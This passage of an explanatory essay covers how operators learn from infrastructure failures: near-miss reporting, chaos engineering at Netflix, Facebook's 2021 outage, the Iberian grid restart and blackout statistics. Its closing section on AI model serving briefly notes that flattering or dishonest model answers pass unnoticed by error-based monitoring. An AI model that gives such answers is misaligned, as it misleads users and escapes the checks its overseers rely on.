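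The Texas record also weakens one of Cook's claims. The conditions behind accidents often return, as frozen power stations did in Texas and trees growing into power lines did in Ohio, even though Cook is right that exactly the same sequence of events is very unlikely to happen again.

### Learning from near misses

Robb called Fern a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. About a million people lost power because ice brought down trees and local lines, but operators never had to disconnect customers to save the wider grid. A larger or colder storm might have forced them to.

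Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters. If one dangerous event in 100 becomes a disaster, an industry with one disaster every ten years has about ten near misses a year to learn from. It can find a recurring weakness in months instead of decades.

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the American aviation regulator and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally does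 not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that cannot punish them. The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, because it can rise either when flying becomes riskier or when pilots trust the system more.

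Cook also cautioned that complex systems always run with some faults, so a review can nearly always find earlier near misses that look like warnings. Before the accident, those events were among many that led to nothing. Investigators therefore have to choose which near misses to review fully, and a good reason to choose one is that only luck prevented harm.

### Why average repair time misleads

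Managers often judge whether reviews are working by the average time taken to repair a failure. The people who run the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, have argued against this measure in their own reports because repair times vary so widely.

Four of the Cloudflare incidents described earlier lasted about 27 minutes, 25 minutes, 25 minutes and six hours. Their average is 109 minutes, although none of them lasted close to 109 minutes. Without the six-hour outage of November 2025, the average would be 26 minutes. One long incident quadruples the average, regardless of what the engineers learned from the others.

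The average length of incidents becomes more reliable only slowly as their number grows. Suppose a company has 25 incidents a year, and the standard deviation of their lengths, a measure of how much they vary, is 1.5 times the average. The typical error in one year's average is then 1.5 / √25, or 30%. For the difference between two years, it is √2 times as large, or about 42%. A real improvement of 10% would be too small to distinguish from that variation, and a lucky year could look like a great success.

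A company can learn more by checking whether it made the changes it agreed to and whether the same conditions appear in later incidents. These checks take more work than calculating an average because somebody has to read the reports.

### Overreacting to the latest incident

Hochstein warns in *The danger of overreaction* that a serious incident can also lead people to change too much. People who normally insist on data become willing to generalise "from a single data point", and they concentrate on the latest risk at the expense of others. The remedy may even create a new danger. In 1988, the American government let several lightning-started fires burn in Yellowstone National Park, and they grew to cover more than a million acres. After a public outcry, it suspended its policy of letting natural fires burn in parks while managers wrote new plans. But putting out every small fire lets dead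 wood build up, which feeds later fires.

One incident can teach people a lot when they knew little before, so Hochstein goes too far in arguing that a recent incident does not improve anyone's ability to predict the future. Texas would have benefited from taking the freeze of 2011 more seriously. Suppose a company considers it equally likely that a certain failure happens once in ten years or once in 100. If the failure then happens this year, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to about 91%. If the company already has 50 years of good records, one more failure should change its estimate much less.

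Changes made after an outage can have side effects. When Arelion and GTT responded to past outages by removing unfamiliar marks from route announcements, they also removed the OTC mark, which helps other networks stop route leaks.

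## Practising failure and recovery

Incident reviews can only cover failures that have already happened. Operators can learn some of the same lessons sooner by causing small failures on purpose, at a time they choose and with engineers ready to respond. They do this mainly to test backups and recovery procedures, which may go unused for years. People often don't notice that a backup has stopped working until the main system fails.

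Suppose that in any month there is a 2% chance that a change elsewhere in the system breaks a backup. If nobody tests it, the chance that it still works after n months is

0.98^n

Suppose a backup system has a 2% chance of breaking each month. If nobody tests it, the chance that it still works is 78% after one year and 48% after three. If engineers test it every month and repair any fault they find, the chance stays at about 98% or higher. They don't need to know in advance what might have broken it, because they can switch to the backup and see whether it works.

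Error-handling code has the same weakness, because programmers mostly test what happens when everything goes well. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

### Fault injection at Netflix

Netflix, the video streaming company, has long run a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines, the rented computers that run its services. It runs only in working hours, so that engineers can respond quickly. Once a month, Netflix also rehearsed losing an entire region of Amazon's cloud. It could not switch off Amazon's data centres, so it sent users' requests to other regions and watched what happened. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook have tested their own systems in similar ways.

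Netflix later built a platform for more precise experiments. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain it with the example of the bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If this service fails, people should still be able to watch videos, even if they have to find their place again. An experiment tests this as follows:

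1. Engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, in this case the number of videos that start successfully each second. They predict that it will stay the same when the bookmark service fails.
2. The platform randomly assigns 1% of users to a test group and another 1% to a comparison group. It gives each group its own small copy of the service that calls the bookmark service. If the original runs on 180 servers, each copy has two.
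3. The platform marks the test group's requests so that every call to the bookmark service returns an error.
4. A monitor counts successful and failed video starts in both groups and reports every second. If the test group suffers too much, the platform stops the experiment. Netflix's usual measurements are about five minutes old, which is too slow for this purpose.
5. The platform removes the fault and compares the two groups statistically.

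The comparison group matters because demand changes during the day. If video starts fall in both groups, the fault is probably not the cause.

Netflix runs these experiments only between 9:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. Together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run while engineers are moving users out of a failing region. These limits reduce the harm a bad result can do. A service with a 99.99% availability target may fail completely for about 4.3 minutes in 30 days. An experiment that stops 1% of users from watching for ten minutes does as much harm as a complete outage of six seconds, which is about 2% of that allowance.

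Netflix tests its live system because some faults appear only when many services interact. In one failure, an overloaded server slowed down, and a program that depended on it ran out of memory because it kept queuing requests. In another, a service returned a temporary error, which a cache stored and then served to other programs. A test copy would have to reproduce the real traffic to reveal such problems, and Netflix could not build a full copy. Other organisations may be more cautious. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found much less about experiments on live systems than about defining normal behaviour and forming a hypothesis.

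There is little measured evidence that fault injection reduces outages. Basiri and colleagues report that all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a machine, which they credit to Chaos Monkey, but they do not compare outages before and after its introduction. They also warn that a successful experiment becomes less reassuring with time. Netflix changes its code and settings hundreds of times a day, so it automates experiments to repeat them.

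### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook could not quickly repair its network in October 2021 because its engineers needed that network to do the work. According to Facebook (2021), staff doing routine maintenance ran a command intended to check the capacity of the backbone between the company's data centres. The command instead disconnected the entire backbone. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

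Facebook's smaller sites ran its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Each site was designed to withdraw its BGP routes automatically if it could not reach the data centres, since this was treated as a sign that the site's own connection was faulty. That makes sense when one site loses its connection, because users can reach another. But when the whole backbone went down, all the sites withdrew their routes. The DNS servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could not find them.

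During the October 2021 outage, Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network, and their separate emergency connection was down too. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate depended on DNS. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also lost access to company email and that their digital badges stopped opening office doors. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but strict security delayed their entry. The company had also made the routers inside hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them.

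In a circular dependence, people need the failed system to repair it. A company can create one by accident when it moves its door locks, passwords and internal messages onto its own network one at a time. Each move may be sensible, and everything works until the network fails.

After engineers restored the backbone, Facebook had to bring its services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical equipment or caused new crashes. Engineers had practised this kind of recovery in "storm" drills, in which they took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never rehearsed losing the backbone. They restored all the services without another systemwide failure.

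The outage lasted about six hours, but Facebook still considered its strict security worth the slower recovery. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk given a year later, described how continuous checks of recovery tools and procedures had helped the company, by then called Meta.

### Cloudflare's emergency access drill

Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, so an outage across its network could lock out the engineers who have to repair it. Its existing emergency access covered few tools and was available to only a handful of people. After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare listed the tools that staff need to monitor, debug and change live systems. It then built backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services.

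Small teams practised with the new system before more than 200 people took part in an engineering-wide drill on 7 April 2026. Automated processes keep the emergency routes working, and drills give engineers the "muscle memory" to use them under pressure. A new communications team also practised, because customers had not always received clear updates on what engineers found in earlier incidents.

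Cloudflare's account reports no timings or failures from the drill, so outsiders cannot judge how well it went. Wider emergency access creates a security risk, since an attacker could try to use the same routes. Facebook accepted slower repairs in return for tighter security, while Cloudflare has accepted some extra security risk to make repairs faster.

### How a black start works

Power companies face a circular dependence too, because most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a complete blackout, operators can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or carry out a black start. REN's *28 April 2025* (2025), a statement by Portugal's grid operator, describes a black start as starting power stations "autonomously from a total power outage". Hydroelectric plants suit black starts because a battery or small diesel generator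 can power the gates that let water into the turbine.

The plant energises a nearby line and supplies a few customers, which creates a small island. Operators gradually add more customers and use the island's power to start other stations. They then join the island to its neighbours. Before closing the switch between two islands, they have to match the frequency, voltage and phase angle on both sides, or the resulting surge could shut both islands down.

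A small island has little inertia, so operators have to add demand in small steps. Suppose its generators are rated at 100 megavolt-amperes in total and store enough energy for three seconds at full output. If operators connect 5 MW of demand, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 5 / (2 × 3 × 100), or about 0.4 hertz per second. With 30 MW, it would fall at 2.5 hertz per second, which could easily black out the island. On an island six times as large, 30 MW would have the same effect as 5 MW on the small one. Portuguese operators used steps of about 5 MW at first, then 10 and later 30, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*.

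### Restarting the Iberian grid

After overvoltage brought down the Iberian grid on 28 April 2025, Spain began its recovery with power from France and Morocco, and later used black starts, which restart power plants without electricity from the grid. Portugal began with black starts at two plants and later received help from Spain (ENTSO-E, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, 2025).

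The early times in the table come from SEP, an association of Polish electrical engineers. The later times come from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), Power Magazine and Red Eléctrica (2025), except those for Portugal's successful starts, which come from Sizzltek wiki's *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

| Time on 28 and 29 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | The Iberian grid collapses. |
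| 12:35 and 12:43 | REN requests black starts at the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. |
| 12:44 | A line from France to Spain is live again. |
| 13:04 | The connection from Morocco to Spain is live again. |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight black-start islands. |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two plants start successfully. |
| 18:36 | A line from Spain reconnects Portugal to the European grid. |
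| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is fully restored. |
| 04:00 | All of Spain's high-voltage substations have power. |
| 07:00 | Spain has restored 99.95% of demand. |

The recovery took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, though some Spanish customers waited longer. According to Modern Power Systems, a Spanish government committee noted that people regarded the recovery as a model by international standards, but the committee also found practices that could have improved it.

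Several black starts failed. Castelo de Bode connected to a nearby substation ten minutes after REN's request, but Portugal had no lasting success until more than three hours later. In Spain, attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The expert panel found that some black-start units were difficult to start. Operators also struggled to keep islands stable because they could not control some of the renewable generation or see what small generators were doing.

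Some local network companies and power stations also lost their phone systems, although the high-voltage grid operators could still use their own. As at Facebook, the failure had disabled equipment that people needed for the repair.

The panel recommended compulsory, realistic tests every three years of black starts and of plants running in islands. It also wanted grid operators, local network companies and major users to train together at least that often. They would practise adding customers, joining islands and deciding who controls an island's frequency. Grid operators and important power stations should have at least 24 hours of reliable voice and data links that do not depend on public phone networks.

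Three years is a long time between tests if faults can appear unnoticed. At the 2% monthly rate in the earlier example, only about half of the plants could still start after three years. Real plants probably change much less often than in that example. According to Digital Substation, a significant change to a plant's voltage regulator or protection equipment would also require a new test.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

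Operators also lose skills they do not use. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can make the operators' remaining work more difficult. Designers leave people the tasks they could not automate, which often include handling unusual failures. People get less practice at handling those failures as the automation becomes more reliable.

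Suppose ten engineers share 100 faults a year, so each handles about ten. If automation takes over 99 of the faults, each engineer handles only about one every ten years. That fault is also likely to be difficult, since the automation could not deal with it.

Bainbridge pointed out that operators who have only been watching the controls have less sense of what the process is doing when they have to take over. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, so asking them to supervise more attentively is not enough. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is not possible. She argued from research into industrial control and did not measure how quickly operators' skills fade in a modern control room.

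Blackouts as large as the Iberian one are so rare that many control room operators could spend most of a career without restarting a grid after a complete collapse. Their only regular practice is in training.

### Unimagined failures and risky drills

The main objection to drills is that people can rehearse only the failures they imagine. Facebook's drills covered the loss of whole regions but not the loss of its backbone. Operators can base drills on past incidents, but those drills will miss any failure that has never happened before.

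Operators can partly prepare for unknown faults by rehearsing the consequences of a failure instead of its cause. The steps of a black start are much the same whether overvoltage or an ice storm caused the blackout. Netflix's platform makes a service return errors or slow down without simulating a particular cause. Basiri and colleagues point out that many faulty releases cause errors, and many shortages of memory or processing power cause delays, so these two tests cover a wide range of faults. The tests would miss fast but wrong answers, such as Cloudflare's bot scores of zero. Bainbridge argued that because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses.

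Drills and tests can also cause real failures. Facebook's outage began with a command meant only to measure capacity. Netflix can limit the danger by experimenting on 1% of its users, but grid operators cannot reasonably black out a country to check whether every separately restarted section will reconnect. They can isolate one power station and a few lines for a test, but that does not show how operators cope when many companies' phones fail and rooftop solar panels reconnect on their own. Joint exercises on a simulator can include those problems, although the results depend on how accurately the simulator represents the grid.

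## The long-run safety record

It is hard to establish whether large failures have become rarer over the decades, because the worst failures are uncommon and operators keep changing what they record. A blackout that stops at a border, or a faulty release that reaches only 1% of users, shows only that a defence worked that day. Power grids have the best long-run data, since American companies have long had to report large blackouts to the government.

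### Large American blackouts, 1984 to 2006

In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found no decrease in the frequency of large blackouts between 1984 and 2006. Grid companies spent the last decades of the twentieth century adding better computers and instruments, which could reasonably have been expected to make such blackouts less frequent.

The study counted a blackout as large if it cut off at least 300 MW of demand or 50,000 customers, the thresholds for compulsory reports. It also scaled each blackout to the demand of the year 2000, so a 300 MW blackout in 1984 counted as 498 MW. Scaling adds older blackouts to the count, which makes a decline easier to find, but the study found no decline, even after excluding blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms, earthquakes and tornadoes.

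The unfiltered count of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from a median of 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterwards. Much of the increase was among the smaller events, which companies may have become more willing to report. Hines and colleagues therefore concluded that large blackouts had not become rarer, but that the evidence was too weak to say they had become more common.

The data have gaps, including most of 1998. They cover only about 4% of the times American customers lose power, so they cannot be used to judge everyday outages. They end in 2006, a few months before NERC's standards became enforceable, so they cannot show whether compulsory rules helped. Extending the series is difficult. Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2025) describe it as dated, partly because of changes in the information available to researchers.

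The blackout record stayed flat while the grid was becoming harder to run. Weron and Simonsen note in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* that companies had begun to sell about half of the electricity generated in America on the wholesale market, over ever longer distances. Better operating practices may have offset the extra strain, so the flat record does not mean that they achieved nothing. Blackout counts alone cannot separate the two effects.

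### NERC's figures since 2020

NERC's *2025 SOR Infographic* (2025) calls the transmission system "demonstrably more reliable and resilient", with shorter and less severe outages. The detailed figures in NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) are more mixed. NERC gives each day a severity score that combines lost generation, lost transmission and lost supply to customers.

| Year | Total of daily scores | Worst day's score | Hours in which operators disconnected customers |
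|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 477.9 | 4.05 | 22.4 |
| 2021 | 536.6 | 26.09 | 70.5 |
| 2022 | 519.3 | 11.26 | 56.5 |
| 2023 | 471.7 | 4.19 | 0 |
| 2024 | 493.0 | 4.68 | 0.4 |

The yearly total has not fallen steadily, and it is a poor guide to disasters. The worst day, 15 February 2021, during the Texas freeze, scored more than five times as high as any day in 2024 but made up less than 5% of the 2021 total. The last column looks much better, but two mild years after three bad ones are weak evidence of a trend.

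Restoration after hurricanes seems to have become faster. Companies took an average of nine days to restore 95% of failed transmission equipment in the large hurricane events of 2019 to 2023, and seven days in those of 2020 to 2024. But the two periods share four years, so the whole difference comes from dropping 2019 and adding 2024. In 2024 Hurricane Helene caused 431 transmission outages, the most in any event since at least 2015. Nearly 50,000 workers helped with the repairs, and companies restored 95% of the equipment in under eight days. Recovery from thunderstorms became slightly slower over the same periods. NERC grades its measure of transmission outage severity as "Monitor", which is below "Improving" and "Stable".

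Power stations became less dependable in 2025, when the forced outage rate of conventional generation reached 9.2%. Coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants accounted for most of the increase. According to Utility Dive, NERC says that most large coal units are over 40 years old and that owners now start and stop many plants designed to run steadily. The American Public Power Association reports that conventional generators still did better in the hardest winter week of 2025, and that NERC credits this partly to winter preparation.

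A grid's operators can improve even as its spare capacity shrinks. Robb told Congress in March 2026 that reliability risk was still rising because demand was growing faster than supply, even though many operating measures showed strong trends.

### Routing incidents and cloud outages

Public counts of routing incidents and cloud outages cannot show a comparable trend. A count of route leaks depends on how many networks feed the public collectors and how sensitive the detection program is, and both change. A doubled count could mean twice as many leaks or just a better detector.

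Cloud companies have no shared reporting threshold like the 300 MW rule, so a company that publishes more reports may be failing more often or may only be more open. Lists of the year's biggest outages do not help much either, because more businesses now depend on a few providers and the same fault attracts more attention than it once did.

For the internet, the better evidence concerns single practices. For example, researchers have found that networks that reject invalid routes send less traffic towards false origins. But that does not show whether routing as a whole is safer than it was in 1997.

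### Why a few blackouts do most of the harm

Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but far more common than a bell curve or an exponential curve would predict. Above about 1,000 MW, Hines and colleagues found a good fit to a power law:

P(X > x) = (1,000 / x)^1.2

The chance that a blackout of at least 1,000 MW exceeds 10,000 MW is 1 / 10^1.2, or about one in 16. The chance that it exceeds 100,000 MW is about one in 250.

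Suppose instead that the chance fell exponentially, by a factor of 16 for every extra 9,000 MW. Blackouts above 10,000 MW would be as common as under the power law. But 100,000 MW is ten steps further, so blackouts above that size would be 16^10, or about a trillion, times rarer than those above 10,000 MW. Planners could safely ignore them, which they can't do under the power law.

Under the power law, blackouts above 10,000 MW are only one in 16 of those above 1,000 MW, but over a long enough period they account for 10^(−0.2), or about 63%, of the lost power. The exact share depends on the largest possible blackout, which is limited by the size of the grid. If that limit were 186,000 MW, the share would be about 43%.

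That limit is Hines and colleagues' estimate of the "100-year blackout", the size with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* notes that it is three times the size of the 2003 blackout. It is also far larger than any blackout in the data, so the estimate depends on the power law holding up to that size.

European records show the same concentration without any extrapolation. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (Rosas-Casals and Solé, 2009) examined events from 2002 to 2008. For the 690 events with data on energy not supplied to customers, the average loss was 552 megawatt-hours and the largest was 180,000. That one event accounted for about 47% of the total loss across the 690.

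In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) estimated that blackouts above 1,000 MW in western North America, though much less common, did roughly 12 times as much total harm as those between 100 and 1,000 MW. This assumes that larger blackouts also last longer. Hines and colleagues had found no significant link between size and duration, although Hines later acknowledged an error in the chart that compared them, on a page of corrections titled *Large Blackouts in North America*. If cost depends only on the amount of power lost, the ratio falls to a little under three.

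### How little a quiet decade proves

With a heavy tail, most years look better than the long-run average, because the average includes disasters that don't happen in most years. To show how misleading this can be, Carreras and colleagues took 111 western blackouts above 100 MW from a 22-year record, about five a year, and simulated 200,000 more from the same distribution. The true average blackout size in the simulation was about 1,500 MW.

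They then checked how closely a short record would match that average. In two-thirds of single years, the five or so blackouts averaged less than 1,000 MW, so the grid would have looked safer than it was. Only 15% of single-year averages came within 500 MW of the true figure, and even ten-year averages came that close only slightly more than half the time. Carreras and colleagues therefore advise against using average blackout size and recommend publishing the whole distribution instead.

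Judging a reform by the absence of disasters is difficult for the same reason. In the western record, a blackout above 10,000 MW happens about once every 11 years. If such events occur at random, the chance of a decade without one is e^(−10/11), or 40%. If a reform halves the rate to one every 22 years, that chance rises to 63%. A decade without such a blackout is then only about 1.6 times as likely with the reform as without it, so it is weak evidence that the reform worked.

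A single bad event can also make a system look less safe than it is. In late 2025, one large event moved WECC's quarterly measure of event severity into its most serious range, although the other events that quarter had little effect.

Operators can partly avoid this problem by measuring the steps that lead to a disaster instead of waiting for one. Carreras and colleagues suggest counting the initial line failures and estimating the average number of further failures each one causes. Neither number has a heavy tail, and one year of data from a large company is enough to estimate the average.

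### Do grids drift towards a critical point?

Some researchers think the heavy tail comes from how people build and repair grids. Their model is a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. The sides get steeper until they can barely hold, and then each new grain may move a few others or start a slide across the whole pile. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the pile reaches that state without anyone adjusting the slope.

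Carreras, Dobson and Newman have argued since the early 2000s that two opposing forces keep power grids near a critical point, where a small fault can cause a blackout of almost any size. Growing demand pushes lines closer to their limits. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the equipment involved, which restores some margin until demand uses it up again.

On this view, preventing small blackouts can sometimes raise the risk of large ones. Suppose operators install controls that keep heavily loaded lines running through minor disturbances. Customers complain less, so owners put off building new lines. Several years later, a disturbance too large for the controls strikes when many lines are near their limits. Carreras and colleagues stress that other measures reduce both kinds of blackout, and that the harmful effect may appear only after a delay. They want planners to consider how each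 measure affects blackouts of every size.

The theory implies that a blackout should influence later ones through the upgrades that follow it. Researchers look for this influence with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 if events have no long-term correlation and higher if they are positively correlated. The results mildly support the theory in eastern North America, where the exponent was 0.60 for power lost and 0.62 for customers affected, but give no clear support in the west, where it was 0.46 and 0.53.

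Weron and Simonsen challenged the theory of self-organised criticality with the same American data, extended to 2002. They argued that the theory requires the gaps between blackouts to be exponentially distributed, as they would be if blackouts started at random at a constant rate. But long gaps were more common than in an exponential distribution, and about 30% of blackouts fell in July and August.

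Carreras and colleagues replied that blackouts can start at random while their average rate changes over the years, and that a mixture of rates produces more long gaps. They also pointed out that the theory is about how a grid responds to a fault and doesn't predict when lightning will strike. The reply seems right, but it means the gaps between blackouts can't support the theory either.

Later tests are consistent with a heavy tail but leave its explanation in doubt. Rosas-Casals and Solé found only moderate support for a power law in Europe's energy and power losses, and concluded that the data did not establish a critical point. The power law covered fewer than one in five events, but this matters less than it might seem because a power law is meant to describe only the largest events, which do most of the harm. A more serious problem for the theory is that their comparison could not distinguish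 a power law from a log-normal curve, which also has a heavy tail but doesn't require a critical point.

Highly optimised tolerance is a rival explanation for the heavy tails. In this account, engineers spend a limited budget protecting against the failures they expect, which leaves the system exposed to rare ones they did not plan for. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) studied failures of individual generators and lines rather than blackouts. Random noise dominated the timing of these failures, with some signs of self-organised criticality over longer periods. The length of the outages fitted highly optimised tolerance better.

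*Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (Po, Yeung and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model of what would follow if the theory were true. At each step, the demand of one randomly chosen customer rises. Any overloaded line breaks, its load moves to other lines, and some of those may break too. The model then repairs each broken line, giving it slightly more capacity than the load that broke it. Repairing only failed lines is enough to keep this grid critical, with cascades that follow a power law. Strengthening lines before they fail moves the grid away from the critical point and suppresses large blackouts.

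The model leaves out voltage, operators and automatic defences, so it cannot show how much early strengthening would help a real grid. But it does give reason to worry about organisations that fix only the cause of their latest incident. The evidence for heavy tails is strong, but the claim that preventing small blackouts can cause large ones has so far rested mainly on models.

### Perrow and the high-reliability researchers

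Since the 1980s, safety researchers have argued over whether a well-run organisation can avoid serious accidents indefinitely. Perrow thought it could not if the system combined complex interactions with tight coupling. Staff on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when parts interact in unexpected ways, but when failures spread quickly there is no time for that, and they have to follow central orders and rehearsed steps. He argued that no organisation can do both at once. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, since each is another component that can interact with the rest.

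Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to run critical systems safely, including American air traffic control, the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, describes flight decks where people followed strict rank in routine work but deferred to whoever had the relevant skill when aircraft were landing in quick succession. Even the most junior sailor had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger. This is evidence against Perrow's claim about authority, because the same crew used central control and local judgement at different times.

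The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. Their record seemed to strongly support the high-reliability view, since no weapon had exploded by accident and no false alarm had started a war. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

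In that case a safety device created the danger, as Perrow's theory predicts, and a person on the scene prevented the worst outcome, as the Berkeley group would expect. Sagan judged that the history overall favoured Perrow's theory. He also found that military organisations often hid or played down their close calls, which kept them from learning. La Porte objected that the Berkeley researchers had described how certain organisations worked but had not claimed that their methods guaranteed safety.

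Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that both sides had confused safety with reliability. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and colleagues argued that a system can have an accident even when every part does what its designers intended. Load shedding in Spain is an example, since the relays worked as designed and made the overvoltage worse. They also argued that air traffic control is not a real test of Perrow's theory. Its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by having controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

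Leveson's point about coupling seems the most useful of these arguments because it turns Perrow's warning into something engineers can act on. Knowing only that a serious accident is inevitable doesn't help them much, since one will eventually happen whether the chance each year is 1% or 0.01%. Over a century, though, the chance of at least one accident is 63% at the higher rate and only 1% at the lower.

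The evidence on failure rates is mixed. The frequency of large American blackouts has stayed flat, which fits Perrow's pessimism, although he did not place grids in his most dangerous category. But the largest, in 2003, began with overgrown trees and an alarm failure that nobody noticed, and the official inquiry judged it preventable. Air traffic control is the best evidence for the high-reliability researchers' view, because it handles so many flights that a low accident rate is unlikely to be luck. Yet in January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators then found thousands of earlier close approaches between helicopters and airliners in the area, in data that officials already had.

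### Studying the survivors

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and a good record can be partly luck. Suppose 100 organisations are equally careful and each has a 5% chance of a serious accident every year. After 20 years, about 36 of them (0.95^20, or 36%) will have had none. A researcher who visits only those 36 will find dedicated staff, frequent training and careful checks, and may conclude that these explain the clean record, even though the other 64 had the same habits.

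Perrow's method has the opposite bias. He started mainly from accidents and looked for complexity and tight coupling in the systems behind them, but many systems with the same properties may have run for decades without attracting attention. A fairer test would be to choose organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents, record their practices and follow them all, though for rare disasters this could take longer than a researcher's career.

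Operators of the internet, Linux and large power grids have had decades to learn from failures because none of those failures destroyed the system. Engineers could restart the grid after the 2003 blackout and repair the Linux kernel after each bad change. A technology destroyed by its first serious failure would leave no such record of gradual improvement.

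## Releasing and monitoring opaque AI models

Companies that offer AI models to the public already test updates on small groups of users, keep old versions so they can go back to them, and monitor their services. How well these practices work depends on the kind of fault. In a serving fault, the model is sound, but the computers and programs that run it fail or corrupt its output. In a behaviour fault, the computers and programs work correctly, but the model gives answers its developer did not want. Engineers know a lot about serving faults from other internet services. Behaviour faults are harder to catch, because a flattering or dishonest answer arrives as quickly as a good one and with the same success code.

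### Faults in serving a model

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that serves AI models. Failures of the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights onto specialised processors and answers users' requests, caused 94 of them (60%). Most of these failures were timeouts or exhausted resources. Infrastructure problems, such as faulty machines, caused another 31 (20%), and errors in a model's configuration caused 25 (16%). The remaining six (4%) were operational failures, such as badly set alerts.

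The table shows how engineers dealt with the incidents.

| Action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored without intervening | 75 | 48% |
| Made an urgent change to code or settings | 44 | 28% |
| Added capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restarted machines or moved work between them | 14 | 9% |
| Sent traffic elsewhere | 7 | 4% |
| Deleted a deployment | 1 | 1% |

Automatic monitoring caught 115 of the incidents (74%) before customers reported them, and 150 of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which customers reach a particular model. Health checks, spare capacity and isolation therefore seem to work for AI services much as they do for other services. But in May, a quarter of the incidents took about 49 hours or more to bring under control, and Ranganathan and colleagues found that urgent code changes took longest.

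The study covers three months at one company. When an incident had several causes, the engineers classified it by the one that came first in the incident summary, so the categories don't show the combinations of causes that a full review would look for. All 156 incidents produced an error code, and only about five consisted mainly of invalid output. An answer that is merely wrong produces no error code, so the low count does not show that bad answers are rare.

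### Anthropic's three bugs

Some serving faults make answers worse without producing errors. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the complaints looked at first like normal variation. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs, which McAllister (2025) describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

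From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error more common, and two days later it affected 16%. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than others. According to Anthropic, the error affected about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool.

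Anthropic introduced the other two bugs on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's processors occasionally gave a high probability to a word that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The remaining bug was in a compiler, which translates code into processor instructions, and it had no visible effect until Anthropic changed its own code. Claude's software chooses each word from the most probable candidates. After that change, its fast method for finding those candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones. Engineers replaced it with an exact method.

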